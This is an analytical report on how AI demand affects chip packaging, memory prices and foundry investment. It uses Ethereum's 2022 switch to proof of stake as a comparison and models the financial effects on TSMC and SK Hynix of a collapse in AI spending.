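In late 2026, Chinese cloud companies began reducing their orders for 2027, partly because they couldn't get enough GPUs and had too much inventory, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. In this small test of what happens when some AI buyers cut back, North American cloud companies quickly bought the released DRAM, leaving little or none for phone and PC makers.

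The outcome for flash was different because the Chinese cuts were larger than the additional North American orders. Flash makers also planned to increase output by 25 to 30% in 2027. TrendForce therefore expects flash contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for all types of flash to fall from the second quarter. Phone and PC makers could then benefit from lower flash prices within months of the cuts, but they would have to wait for cheaper DRAM until AI buyers as a group wanted less of it.

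## What general computing gains from AI-funded packaging and memory work

AI demand has made memory more expensive for everyone, but it also funds better ways to build and connect chips. Other buyers benefit when these techniques reach PCs, phones and ordinary servers at an acceptable price. Several have, but most of those began in general computing before the AI boom. The newest packages and optical links depend most on AI money and have little use outside very large computers.

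### How CoWoS connects a processor to its memory

On an ordinary circuit board, the wires between a processor and its memory are so wide that the chips must sit far apart, and sending signals across the gap takes time and power. CoWoS places the chips next to each other on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much finer wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space for a modern AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

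The main steps, which WikiChip also describes, are:

1. TSMC makes interposers on a silicon wafer, with fine wiring on top and copper-filled vertical holes running down into the silicon.
2. It places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer and attaches them with tiny solder connections called microbumps.
3. It grinds away the back of the wafer until it reaches the copper, then adds larger solder bumps there.
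4. It cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that links the package to the rest of the computer.

A lithography machine can print a little over 800 square millimeters in one exposure, an area known as the reticle size. TSMC makes larger interposers by joining several exposures. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives a limit of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimeters, for all-silicon interposers. For bigger packages, TSMC recommends interposers made mainly of polymer and copper. One type, CoWoS-L, adds small silicon bridges where chips need the densest wiring.

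### A technology that waited for a customer

Shang-Yi Chiang, who led research and development at TSMC, proposed the interposer with graphics chips in mind after returning to the company in 2009. His team's simulations showed that the distance between a GPU and its memory caused losses of about 30% in speed and 60% in power, and that eliminating those losses would match the gain from almost two generations of process technology. Morris Chang gave him the 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment he asked for, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022).

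Nvidia liked the idea but didn't buy the packaging. One of its executives complained that TSMC wanted a 30% margin while packaging companies accepted 5%, and that TSMC was less flexible about holding inventory. Chiang later realized that an untested package was also a serious risk for any customer.

The first buyer was Xilinx, which made chips whose circuits customers could configure after manufacture. Xilinx used the interposer to join four dies into one very large chip, with roughly 10,000 connections between dies, according to PCD&F's *Xilinx Announcement Heralds Era of Silicon Interposers*. DigiTimes reported the first shipments of this chip, the Virtex-7 2000T. By October 2013 Xilinx was selling a family of CoWoS chips for uses such as networking, medical imaging and testing other companies' chip designs (TSMC, 2013).

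Xilinx initially ordered only 50 wafers a month, and Chiang says he became a joke within TSMC. He learned why demand was so low over dinner with a Qualcomm executive, who said he would pay no more than one cent per square millimeter. CoWoS cost seven cents, so packaging a 100-square-millimeter phone processor would cost $7 instead of $1. TSMC then developed InFO, which sacrificed some performance to reach the one-cent target and helped win Apple's business.

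Nvidia adopted CoWoS in 2016 for the P100, whose interposer measured 1,200 square millimeters. At seven cents per square millimeter, the interposer would have cost $84, a small part of the accelerator's price, which was thousands of dollars.

### HBM and the Radeon Fury X

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies on top of a base die that manages communication with the processor. Microbumps link the vertical copper connections in each die to those in the next. The first generation had 1,024 data connections per stack, compared with 32 for a typical graphics memory chip. Each carried one gigabit per second, so a stack could transfer 128 gigabytes per second. HBM4 doubles the data connections to 2,048 and runs each one much faster.

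AMD started the work in 2008 because graphics memory was using too much power and space, and later brought in SK Hynix to make the memory. The first graphics card with HBM was a gaming card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, which AMD (2015) scheduled for release that June. Its four memory stacks sat on an interposer made by UMC, another Taiwanese foundry.

Slides from AMD (2015) list HBM at 42.6 gigabytes per second per watt, four times the figure for GDDR5, then the standard graphics memory. At those rates, the card's 512 gigabytes per second of bandwidth would take about 12 watts with HBM and 48 watts with GDDR5.

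### Techniques that PCs and servers already use

Chiplets are small dies that a manufacturer combines in one package instead of making a single large chip. They are cheaper largely because each defect ruins less silicon. If defects occur at random, the share of working dies is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area.

AMD's first EPYC server processor, released in 2017, used four dies of 213 square millimeters each. The Next Platform reports that this took about 10% more silicon than a single 32-core die would have. If there were one defect per 1,000 square millimeters, about 81% of the small dies would work but only 46% of the large ones, so the chiplet version would need 37% less silicon per working processor. AMD similarly estimated that the four-die version cost 0.59 times as much as the single die would have, according to TechPowerUp (2017).

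In 2019 AMD extended the approach to desktop PCs. It used TSMC's 7-nanometer process for the processor cores and an older, cheaper process for memory and input/output circuits, which benefit less from small transistors. A single-die version of its 16-core desktop chip would have cost more than twice as much to make, according to Notebookcheck's *AMD says chiplet design can cut costs by more than half*. These processors didn't need CoWoS, because ordinary substrates had enough wiring to connect their dies. AMD brought chiplets to its MI300X AI accelerator in 2023 (AMD, 2024), so in this case the technique moved from PCs and servers to AI.

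Stacked cache also came to general computing first. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need soon. In 2022 AMD began selling desktop and server chips with an extra cache die bonded to the processor die. AMD attached the dies with hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly, without solder, and so allows many more connections in the same area. Sony had used hybrid bonding in phone camera sensors since 2016.

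In a 2021 demonstration, AMD reported that stacked cache improved a 12-core desktop processor's performance in games by an average of about 15% at the same clock speed. Stacked cache can now add fairly little to a processor's price. TechSpot's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2* (2026) lists AMD's 16-core 9950X at $650 and the version with one stacked cache at $700. A version with two costs $900, but in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 review*, the second cache improved performance by an average of only 0.8% across 17 games.

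Intel's EMIB puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a full interposer. Intel used it in a laptop processor in 2018 and in its main server processors from 2023. EMIB-T, the version now attracting AI customers, adds vertical connections through the bridges to deliver power more directly. Its reported yield is about 90%, compared with more than 98% for TSMC's newest large CoWoS package, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026).

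That difference matters because a failed package can ruin everything inside it. If each package holds $12,000 worth of dies and memory, failures add about $245 to the cost of each working package at a 98% yield and $1,333 at 90%. AI customers will pay for much of the work of raising EMIB-T's yield, and Intel could use what it learns in its server processors. PC processors would gain less because the parts inside them are much cheaper.

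LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM that memory makers developed for phones, has moved in the opposite direction, into AI servers. Laptop makers had already adopted removable LPDDR modules when Nvidia and the memory companies created a version for AI servers, called SOCAMM. Micron said in 2025 that its SOCAMM modules used a third of the power of standard server memory.

Ordinary servers could save power by using the same modules, but as the modules spread, AI also competes directly with phones for the same kind of memory. Each CPU in Nvidia's newest racks has 1,536 gigabytes of it, enough for 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

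### HBM and interposers are still too expensive for most PCs

HBM works in a PC, as the Fury X proved, but gamers got little for its higher cost. Custom PC Review listed the Fury X beside an AMD card that used GDDR5:

| | Fury X (HBM) | AMD's GDDR5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $649 | $430 |
| Memory capacity | 4 gigabytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 512 gigabytes per second | 384 gigabytes per second |

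The Fury X also had 45% more processing units, so HBM doesn't explain the whole price difference. Even with that much bandwidth, it was 3% slower at 4K resolution than Nvidia's GTX 980 Ti, which used GDDR5. TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon R9 Fury X 4 GB Review* listed the card's small memory capacity as a drawback. AMD put HBM in a few later game cards, then returned to conventional graphics memory for its new gaming line in 2019, so gamers had mostly lost HBM before the generative AI boom began.

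AI demand has greatly increased HBM production, but HBM is still too expensive for gamers. At the HBM4 prices TrendForce expects for 2027, 16 gigabytes would cost between $384 and $704, whereas Nvidia launched the entire RTX 5070 graphics card at $549.

Interposers don't seem to have become cheap either. Epoch AI's estimates of CoWoS capacity and spending imply that the four largest accelerator designers paid roughly $15,000 per wafer in 2025, or about 20 cents per square millimeter. This price is not directly comparable with Chiang's seven cents, which was a cost, and today's packages are more complicated. But it is far above the one cent that Qualcomm was willing to pay.

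In July 2026 the industry body JEDEC published SPHBM4, a newer standard that might reduce the packaging cost. It connects HBM4 memory to a processor through a narrower, faster link that works on an ordinary substrate, without an interposer. Buyers would still have to pay for the HBM.

### Packages and optical links for very large systems

TSMC began mass production of a 5.5-reticle CoWoS package in 2026. Chang and Chao report that the company plans a 14-reticle package with room for 20 HBM stacks in 2028 and a package with room for 24 in 2029. A 14-reticle interposer would cover about 12,000 square millimeters, more than seven times the area of a current AMD desktop processor's whole package.

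Twenty HBM4 stacks in one package could transfer about 40 terabytes per second, some 400 times as much as the memory in a typical desktop PC. If each stack held 36 gigabytes, the memory alone would cost $17,000 to $32,000 at TrendForce's forecast prices. Some scientific supercomputers could make good use of such a package, but no PC or ordinary server needs one.

Packages this large also fit poorly on round wafers. Only three square interposers with 110-millimeter sides fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, covering about half of it. A square panel with 500-millimeter sides would hold 16, covering 77% of it. TSMC is developing a panel-based method, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), to control future costs, according to 张.

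Samsung used a simpler form of panel packaging for a smartwatch processor in 2018. AI demand is now funding the work to adapt it to very large packages with much denser wiring. If that lowers the cost per square millimeter enough, makers of server processors could benefit later. They have less to gain than makers of AI chips, though, because their smaller packages waste less of a round wafer.

When thousands of accelerators work together, data centers use light for the longer connections between them because copper wires lose more of a signal as distance and speed increase. The parts that convert electrical signals into light usually sit at the edge of a server or switch. TSMC's COUPE (compact universal photonic engine) moves the conversion inside the chip package, so the electrical signal travels only a short distance.

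COUPE entered production by July 2026, and Wei expected it to become "fairly important" over the next few years because AI data centers need more bandwidth and lower power use (TSMC). Supercomputers and large cloud data centers also have long connections between chips, so they could adopt it too. Phones and laptops gain almost nothing from it because their chips are only centimeters apart.

### How much of this depended on AI

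Many of these techniques would have arrived without the AI boom, because companies had already put them in other products.

| Technique | Early product outside AI | Early data-center accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | Xilinx Virtex-7 2000T, 2011 | Nvidia P100, 2016 |
| HBM | AMD Radeon R9 Fury X, 2015 | Nvidia P100, 2016 |
| Chiplets in current AMD processors | AMD EPYC, 2017 | AMD MI300X, 2023 |
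| Hybrid bonding in processors | AMD desktop and server chips, 2022 | AMD MI300X, 2023 |

CoWoS would probably have survived as well. TSMC counted more than 60 CoWoS designs in production or development by August 2019. Some were AI chips, but NEC and Fujitsu also used CoWoS in supercomputer processors.

The case that AI increased production is stronger than the case that it drove invention. CoWoS capacity grew from Xilinx's 50 wafers a month to at least 65,000 at the end of 2025, mostly for AI accelerators. Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026 (TSMC). In dollars, that is about $7 billion in 2024, more than $12 billion in 2025, and $21 billion to $25 billion in 2026 if "low teens" means 12 to 14%.

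General computing gets only part of the benefit from this expansion. TSMC plans to increase its capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, its 3D stacking technology, by more than 80% a year through 2027. AMD's stacked-cache processors use SoIC, so PC and server buyers could get more of them if AI chips don't take the new capacity first. PCs rarely use CoWoS, so they gain little from its added capacity.

Investment in memory factories may be more widely useful, because the same machines can make both HBM and ordinary DRAM. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the lithography machines that print the finest features. Phone and PC makers would benefit once AI buyers no longer needed everything those machines produce.

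## Ethereum's switch to proof of stake as a test of losing a major source of demand

On September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum stopped using graphics cards, and Nvidia and AMD permanently lost a large group of buyers. The episode is a useful test of what happens when one kind of computing suddenly ends, but a limited one, because mining was much smaller than AI is now and most of the fall in demand came before the switch.

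### Why miners bought graphics cards

Ethereum keeps a shared record of payments that no single company controls, so it needs a way to decide who may add the next batch. Until 2022 it used proof of work, in which computer operators called miners raced to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error. The winner added the batch and received new coins. A miner's chance of winning depended on its share of the network's total computing power, so miners bought more hardware whenever the coins were worth enough to pay for it.

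Bitcoin miners had moved from graphics cards to chips built only for Bitcoin's puzzle. But Ethereum's puzzle depended heavily on memory, which favored graphics cards because their processors have a fast connection to GDDR memory, as the market analyst Jon Peddie explains in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*. Ethereum miners took in more than $2 billion in May 2021 alone, according to The Block's *Nvidia* (2021).

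Under proof of stake, owners deposit coins as security, and the network picks one of them at random to add each batch of transactions. An ordinary computer can do this work, and a faster one earns nothing extra. After the switch, solving the old puzzle earned no ether, Ethereum's currency. SiliconANGLE's *Ethereum completes 'Merge' upgrade, transforming the blockchain forever* (2022) reported that mining equipment stopped working on the network that day. The graphics cards could still run games.

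### How many cards miners bought

Nvidia sells most of its cards through other companies, so it often can't tell who ends up using them. Many owners used the same card for both gaming and mining. Outsiders have tried several ways to estimate miners' share.

Peddie compared sales of graphics cards with sales of PCs. Professional miners put many cards in one machine, so a sudden rise in cards per PC suggests that miners are buying. From this he estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards, worth $500 million, in the first quarter of 2021. He put this at 25% of cards shipped, but that share probably covers only midrange and high-end models. About 12 million desktop cards shipped in an average quarter during the boom, and 700,000 is only about 6% of that.

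Bitpro Consulting, which buys and refurbishes mining hardware, made a much higher estimate: Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics processors over 18 months, not counting gamers who mined on the side, according to TechSpot's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards*. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided that sum by the average card price of $1,056 and got 14.2 million cards. That is 19% of the desktop cards shipped between late 2020 and early 2022, or about 10% if laptop graphics chips are included. The number of cards would be lower if miners paid more than the average price.

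Nvidia sold $550 million of special mining cards in fiscal 2022, about 2% of its revenue, which gives a firm minimum for its sales to miners. In one quarter it sold $266 million of them after forecasting $400 million, according to Blockworks' *With Slow Mining Sales is Nvidia an Ethereum Macro Proxy?*. These cards had no video output, so miners couldn't resell them to gamers, which probably made ordinary gaming cards more attractive to miners. Nvidia also slowed Ethereum mining on many of its gaming cards, but miners found ways around much of the restriction.

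### The settlement over Nvidia's disclosures

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), Nvidia knew more about an earlier mining boom than it told investors. In May 2022 the SEC announced that Nvidia would pay $5.5 million to settle charges over two quarterly reports from fiscal 2018. The SEC found that Nvidia had reported strong growth in gaming revenue without disclosing that mining was a significant cause. It also found that Nvidia had mentioned crypto demand in other parts of the business, which gave the impression that gaming was largely unaffected. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

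The regulator also found that senior managers wanted to capture mining demand while sheltering the gaming business, according to ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*. This doesn't prove that Nvidia had an exact figure for mining demand. Nvidia still maintained in its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) that it could not estimate mining's effect on demand "with any reasonable degree of precision". But a company can know that a group of buyers matters without knowing how much it buys, and it may prefer investors to think the sales are more dependable than they are.

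### Most of the fall came before the switch

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue ($ billion) | Professional visualization revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2022 | 3.62 | 0.62 |
| July 31, 2022 | 2.04 | 0.50 |
| October 30, 2022 | 1.57 | 0.20 |
| January 29, 2023 | 1.83 | 0.23 |

Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue fell by $2.05 billion between the first and third quarters of fiscal 2023. About 77% of that drop had happened by the end of July, more than six weeks before Ethereum's switch. Gaming revenue then rose in the first full quarter after the switch.

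Miners had reasons to stop buying cards well before the switch. Ether had already lost 70% of its value in 2022 when Tom's Hardware reported Bitpro's estimate. Miners also needed enough time before the switch to earn back the price of a card. In January 2018, Morgan Stanley estimated that they earned about $1.76 a day per card, according to Fortune (2018). At that rate a $500 card takes more than nine months to pay for itself, so a miner who expected the switch in September would have stopped buying by the previous December. Nvidia's sales of special mining cards fit this pattern, falling to about $24 million in the quarter to January 2022 and to almost nothing after that.

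Gaming graphics cards were also selling badly for reasons unrelated to mining. Pandemic buying had ended, inflation was straining household budgets, and lockdowns were hurting sales in China. Worldwide PC shipments in the last quarter of 2022 were 28% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC.

Nvidia's professional visualization segment provides a rough comparison, because miners had little reason to buy workstation cards. Its revenue fell 60% in the quarter when Ethereum switched, while gaming revenue fell 23%. Nvidia attributed both declines to cutting shipments so that its partners could clear unsold stock. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022) adds that the quarterly fall in gaming came mainly from laptops, which few large miners used.

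If miners had supplied a fifth of gaming revenue in the quarter to May 2022, losing all of them would have cost Nvidia about $0.7 billion, roughly a third of the later drop. Mining's true share of the drop could be higher, since miners favored expensive cards and also hurt sales of new cards by selling their old ones. Nvidia told analysts in August 2022 that it had expected mining to contribute less but could not quantify mining's part in the decline (Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript*).

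### Unsold stock, prices and used cards

Nvidia recorded $2.17 billion of inventory charges in fiscal 2023, slightly more than half of them for parts it had promised to buy but no longer expected to need. During the shortage, it had placed orders it couldn't cancel, so it absorbed much of the loss before its suppliers did. The charges covered data-center chips as well as game chips, and Nvidia blamed weak demand, particularly in China, so they don't measure the cost of losing miners. The $702 million charge in the quarter of the switch was mostly for data-center products.

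Gamers benefited from the glut. In early 2021, high-end cards sold for an average of $1,358, and cards on eBay often cost twice the retail price. By June 2022, Fortune (2022) was reporting a forecast that new cards would soon sell below their list prices. In *Nvidia Q3 FY23 results*, Patrizio (2022) described a "precipitous drop" in used prices as well.

Nvidia's next generation didn't offer the same savings across the range. The RTX 4080 launched at $1,199, compared with $699 for the RTX 3080 two years earlier, although the cheaper RTX 4060 started at $299, $30 less than its predecessor. Gamers therefore saved mainly by buying used cards and discounted old stock.

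Fortune (2022) reported that some miners moved to Ethereum Classic, an older branch of the network that still used proof of work. Ethereum Classic could support only a fraction of them, because its coins were worth far less than Ethereum's and each new miner reduced everyone else's share. Other miners sold their cards. Nvidia said the switch may have increased resales and hurt demand for some new products, especially cheap ones. A few mining companies found other uses for their sites and expertise. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner, became a large supplier of AI computing, but mostly with new data-center GPUs.

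### No visible effect on process development

In October 2022, a month after the switch, TSMC cut its capital budget for the year from about $40 billion to $36 billion. It attributed half the cut to late tool deliveries and half to the outlook for demand, which had weakened across phones and PCs. Spending fell again in 2023, to about $30 billion. N3 still entered volume production in December 2022, within the period TSMC had planned, and N2 remained scheduled for 2025.

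Mining was too small to explain these cuts. If one wafer yields 100 working graphics chips, Bitpro's 14.2 million cards needed about 8,000 wafers a month, while TSMC ships more than a million a month across all its processes. Many of those 8,000 came from Samsung, which made the chips for Nvidia's RTX 30 cards.

Nvidia didn't slow its own development either. Its research spending rose 39% in fiscal 2023, and it launched the RTX 4090 within weeks of the switch. The card sold out in many places even as older models sat in warehouses.

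### The mining bust of 2018

Miners had also left in an earlier bust, without any change in Ethereum's rules. By Peddie's count, graphics card sales rose from about 34 per 100 PCs in 2014 to as many as 70 during the boom of 2016 to 2018. Ether then lost more than 90% of its value between January and December 2018. In the quarter to January 2019, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46% from the previous quarter, from $1.76 billion to $954 million. Weak demand in China and a slow start for the RTX 20 series also contributed to the fall.

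That drop was close to the 44% fall in the quarter to July 2022, so a collapse in crypto prices and an oversupply of cards can produce such a fall without a new protocol. The 2018 bust also affected TSMC, which made chips for Bitcoin miners, but TSMC began producing N7 that year and increased its capital spending in 2019.

Gaming revenue took longer to recover after 2022 than after the previous slump. It was almost back to its earlier level by the quarter to October 2019, and miners returned in large numbers when ether's price rose in late 2020. After 2022 Ethereum miners had no reason to return, and gaming revenue didn't pass $3.62 billion again until the quarter to April 2025. Pandemic buying as well as mining had inflated that level, so the slow recovery isn't all due to the switch.

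### How closely AI resembles mining

| | Ethereum mining before the switch | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Nvidia's revenue | Perhaps a tenth | About 93%, counting all data-center sales |
| Use of leading-edge wafers | Almost none | Just under 60% of TSMC's N3, by forecast |
| Other uses for the finished hardware | Gamers could use most cards immediately | Few outside data centers |
| Advance notice | Years, though the date kept moving | Little in a crash, possibly years under a planned limit |
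| New demand waiting | Data centers | No market of similar size |

The first two rows show why mining is a poor guide to the funding effect. Chipmakers could lose demand from Ethereum mining without rethinking a process node because that demand had never funded one. N3's smooth progress in 2022 is therefore very weak evidence about whether A14 would arrive on time if AI orders disappeared.

The episode is more informative about crowding out. When miners left, other buyers got cheaper hardware within months, partly because a gamer could use a miner's card without modifying it. A large AI accelerator has no display output and needs a specialized server with heavy-duty power and cooling. If AI demand fell, phone and PC makers would have to wait for factories to switch wafers and memory lines to their products, and they could not use the HBM already in AI servers.

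Years of notice didn't prevent a glut of GPUs. Nvidia had warned in May 2021 that the switch could reduce demand for GPUs, and Locke (2022), in *Ethereum completes ambitious merge upgrade to proof-of-stake model*, described the change as "years-in-the-making". In the quarter to July 2022, Nvidia's revenue was $1.4 billion below its forecast, mainly because of lower gaming revenue (Nvidia, 2022). Repeated delays had made the date of the switch hard to plan around, and the economy slowed at the same time.

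In fiscal 2023, growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue more than made up for the fall in its gaming revenue. The next year, data-center revenue more than tripled, while gaming revenue grew 15%, according to the company's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. A supplier that lost AI demand would need a new market many times larger than the one that replaced mining.

### A limit that needed no control on hardware

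Ethereum's community ended the network's demand for graphics cards for mining by changing its software. No government restricted the cards, and no manufacturer had to identify miners. Gamers kept full use of their cards, whereas Nvidia had earlier altered the hardware of products that gamers bought to try to slow mining.

The community could make the switch because Ethereum's users wanted secure payments, which proof of stake could provide with far less computing than the proof-of-work puzzle. AI companies, by contrast, buy computing because it produces the models and answers they sell. More efficient software can reduce the computing needed for a given answer, but a company may use the freed computing to train a larger model or serve more customers.

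Ethereum also had an unusual way of making everyone comply. A coin is valuable only if other people accept it, so once most users and exchanges followed the new rules, a miner who stayed with the old ones earned coins that few people wanted. Even miners who opposed the switch had to stop. By contrast, an AI model remains useful to its owner even if every other developer has agreed to train smaller ones, and the chips those developers give up become available to anyone who refuses.

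A voluntary agreement among AI companies could therefore spare ordinary computers, as Ethereum's switch did, but it would need another way to keep its members from defecting. It would also need the consent of companies that stand to lose revenue, whereas Ethereum did not need its miners to agree.

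## What a collapse in AI spending would do to chip investment

If cloud companies suddenly canceled much of their planned AI spending, chipmakers would lose sales within months and cut their capital budgets within about a year. Buyers of other chips would notice the lack of new factories only two to four years later. TSMC could stay profitable through a severe fall in orders, but toolmakers and memory makers would probably suffer more.

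### How a fall in orders would spread

If the largest cloud companies halved their accelerator orders in a single quarter, Nvidia and other chip designers would lose sales first, while still owing money to their suppliers. If Nvidia spends about a quarter of its revenue on making its products, its $390 billion of supply commitments equal more than three years of purchases at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia could probably postpone or renegotiate some of these commitments, but not all, as its inventory charges in fiscal 2023 showed.

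The delays below are rough estimates, based partly on Epoch AI's production lags and on the lead times that TSMC has given.

| Stage | Time before the cut arrives | What companies would struggle to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator sales | Weeks | Designers' orders for wafers, memory and packaging |
| HBM and CoWoS | One to three months | Stacks and packages in production, long-term memory agreements |
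| Processor wafers | Three to six months | Wafers already in the fab |
| Factory use and margins | Two to three quarters | Depreciation and most pay |
| Capital budgets | Two to four quarters | Half-finished buildings, machines close to delivery |
| Toolmakers' sales | Two to six quarters | Parts for machines they are building |
| Output from new fabs | Two to four years | Little, since a chipmaker can leave a finished building empty |
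| Later process nodes | Five years or more | Little, since TSMC can slow development |

A cut in AI spending would not idle chip factories at first, because customers want more chips than the factories can make. If customers want 130 wafers and TSMC can make 100, a 20% cut still leaves demand for 104. No one knows how long the excess demand would last, because customers who fear a shortage order more than they need. In 2001 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory, much of it parts it had ordered when they were scarce.

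Toolmakers would lose a larger share of their sales than chipmakers, because toolmakers' sales depend on growth in capacity. For example, a foundry with 1,000 machines might replace 50 a year and buy another 150 to expand. If it stopped expanding, its orders would fall by 75%, even if it still used all 1,000. In 2009 world chip sales fell 9%, while sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, fell 46%. Tools were in short supply in October 2026, according to 张, so other chipmakers might take some of the machines that TSMC gave up.

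### TSMC after losing a third of its sales

TSMC's forecast implies revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, and its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter. At a 66% margin for the year, making the chips would cost about $60 billion. The example below assumes that half of this cost is fixed and that the rest, such as materials, varies with output.

If TSMC then loses a third of its orders at unchanged prices, revenue falls to $117 billion. Variable costs drop from $30 billion to $20 billion, but fixed costs stay at $30 billion. That leaves a gross profit of about $67 billion, a margin of 57.5%. A third of revenue is about half of the HPC platform's share in the third quarter, so this would be a severe AI crash in which some AI orders continue.

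| Orders lost | Change in prices | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin if 50% of costs are fixed | Gross margin if 70% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 176 | 66% | 66% |
| One-third | None | 117 | 57.5% | 54% |
| One-third | −10% | 106 | 53% | 49% |
| One-third | −20% | 94 | 47% | 43% |
| Half | None | 88 | 49% | 42% |
| Half | −20% | 70 | 36% | 28% |

In January 2026 TSMC said it could earn a gross margin of 56% or more over a full business cycle. If half its costs are fixed, losing a third of its orders would leave its margin slightly above that level. Cutting prices by 20% as well would then reduce the margin by more than the lost orders did. TSMC has less reason than most chipmakers to cut prices that far, because it has few rivals and did not raise prices as much as the shortage allowed.

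TSMC's results during the financial crisis suggest that half is a reasonable guess for the share of costs that are fixed. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2008, its revenue fell about 31% and its gross margin dropped from about 46% to 31%. If prices held steady, roughly 60% of its costs were fixed. By the first quarter of 2009, revenue was 58% below its third-quarter level and the margin was about 19%, which implies a fixed share nearer 40%. By then, the company had had more time to cut costs.

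Fixed costs could also rise after a crash, because TSMC starts depreciating machines bought in 2026 only when it puts them to use. If fixed costs were 20% higher, the 57.5% margin would fall to about 52%.

TSMC would still have enough money to invest. If it lost a third of its orders and prices did not change, it would generate roughly $68 billion a year in cash. This assumes unchanged operating expenses and about $24 billion of depreciation, which reduces profit but not cash. That would cover the 2026 capital budget, but not also the dividend of about $20 billion. TSMC also held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. In the worst case in the table, those reserves would cover the same budget and dividend for a little over two years, ignoring debt repayments.

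If AI spending collapsed, TSMC would cut its capital budget, because it would not want to fill new buildings with machines it didn't need. Research would be easier to protect because it costs much less. From 2021 to 2025, TSMC spent $30 billion on research and development and $167 billion on capital expenditure, so it could make deep cuts to construction and still keep the engineers who develop new nodes.

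A collapse in AI spending would threaten A16 and A12 the most, since TSMC is aiming both nodes mainly at data-center chips. A14 is safer if SemiAnalysis is right that Apple will take two-thirds of it. TSMC might build fewer A14 fabs but keep the 2028 start date. Later nodes are harder to predict. Each costs more than the last, and without AI customers TSMC might leave longer gaps between them.

### Memory makers depend on scarcity

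SK Hynix's operating margin of 80% is higher than TSMC's 59%, but it may not offer better protection because it depends on prices for ordinary DRAM, which rose about fivefold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and costs of about 21 trillion. If prices halved and nothing else changed, its operating profit would fall 63%, to about 31 trillion won.

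DRAM prices would have to fall about 81% to return to their level of a year earlier. If the prices of everything SK Hynix sells fell that much, its quarterly revenue would be about 20 trillion won and it would make a small loss. This estimate is too pessimistic, because HBM prices had risen much less than ordinary DRAM prices and so have less far to fall, and because the company would pay smaller bonuses. Even so, a memory maker could lose nearly all its profit without losing any orders, whereas TSMC's profit depends more on how full its factories are.

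Long-term agreements would soften the fall. If they limited the price drop to 30% for half of SK Hynix's output, while the price of the other half fell 80%, the average price would drop 55%, and the company would still keep about 55% of its revenue as operating profit. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that such contracts are replacing the memory industry's cycle of boom and bust, at least for now.

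No slump has yet tested the contracts. A cloud company with too much memory might ask for new terms, and a supplier that wanted its future business would have reason to agree. SK Hynix may also have less cash if a slump comes. Ganglani reports that it plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, slightly more than its cash net of debt at the end of September. Much of the money comes from gains on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese flash maker.

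### What happened in earlier crashes

Past downturns reduced capacity more reliably than they delayed new processes. The figures below are approximate.

| Company and downturn | Annual revenue | Capital expenditure | Next process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2001 | $33.7 billion in 2000, $26.5 billion in 2001 | $7.3 billion in 2001, $3.7 billion in 2003 | 90-nanometer processors arrived in early 2004, a few months late |
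| Intel, 2008–2009 | $37.6 billion in 2008, $35.1 billion in 2009 | $5.2 billion in 2008, $4.5 billion in 2009 | 32-nanometer processors arrived on time in January 2010 |
| TSMC, 2008–2009 | NT$333 billion in 2008, NT$296 billion in 2009 | $1.9 billion in 2008, $2.7 billion in 2009 | 28-nanometer volume production began in 2011, more than a year late |
| Micron, 2023 | $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022, $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023 | $12 billion in fiscal 2022, $7 billion in fiscal 2023 | 1-gamma DRAM moved from 2024 to 2025 |

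The 2001 crash most resembles the one investors now fear. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to build networks, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent some of them money to buy the equipment. When customers failed, the equipment makers lost sales and the money they had lent. World chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004.

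Intel halved its capital expenditure between 2001 and 2003 but kept spending around $4 billion a year on research. Its 90-nanometer process arrived slightly late, partly because the new chips leaked current and ran hot. Competition with AMD gave Intel a strong reason to keep funding research, and PC buyers still wanted faster processors.

The 2008–2009 recession was much shorter. In February 2009, near the low point of the downturn, Intel announced it would spend $7 billion on US factories for its 32-nanometer process. TSMC at first planned to cut its 2009 budget, then raised it after Morris Chang returned as chief executive that June. The delay to TSMC's 28-nanometer process probably had more to do with technology than money, because the company was adopting a new kind of transistor gate and had struggled with yields on the previous node.

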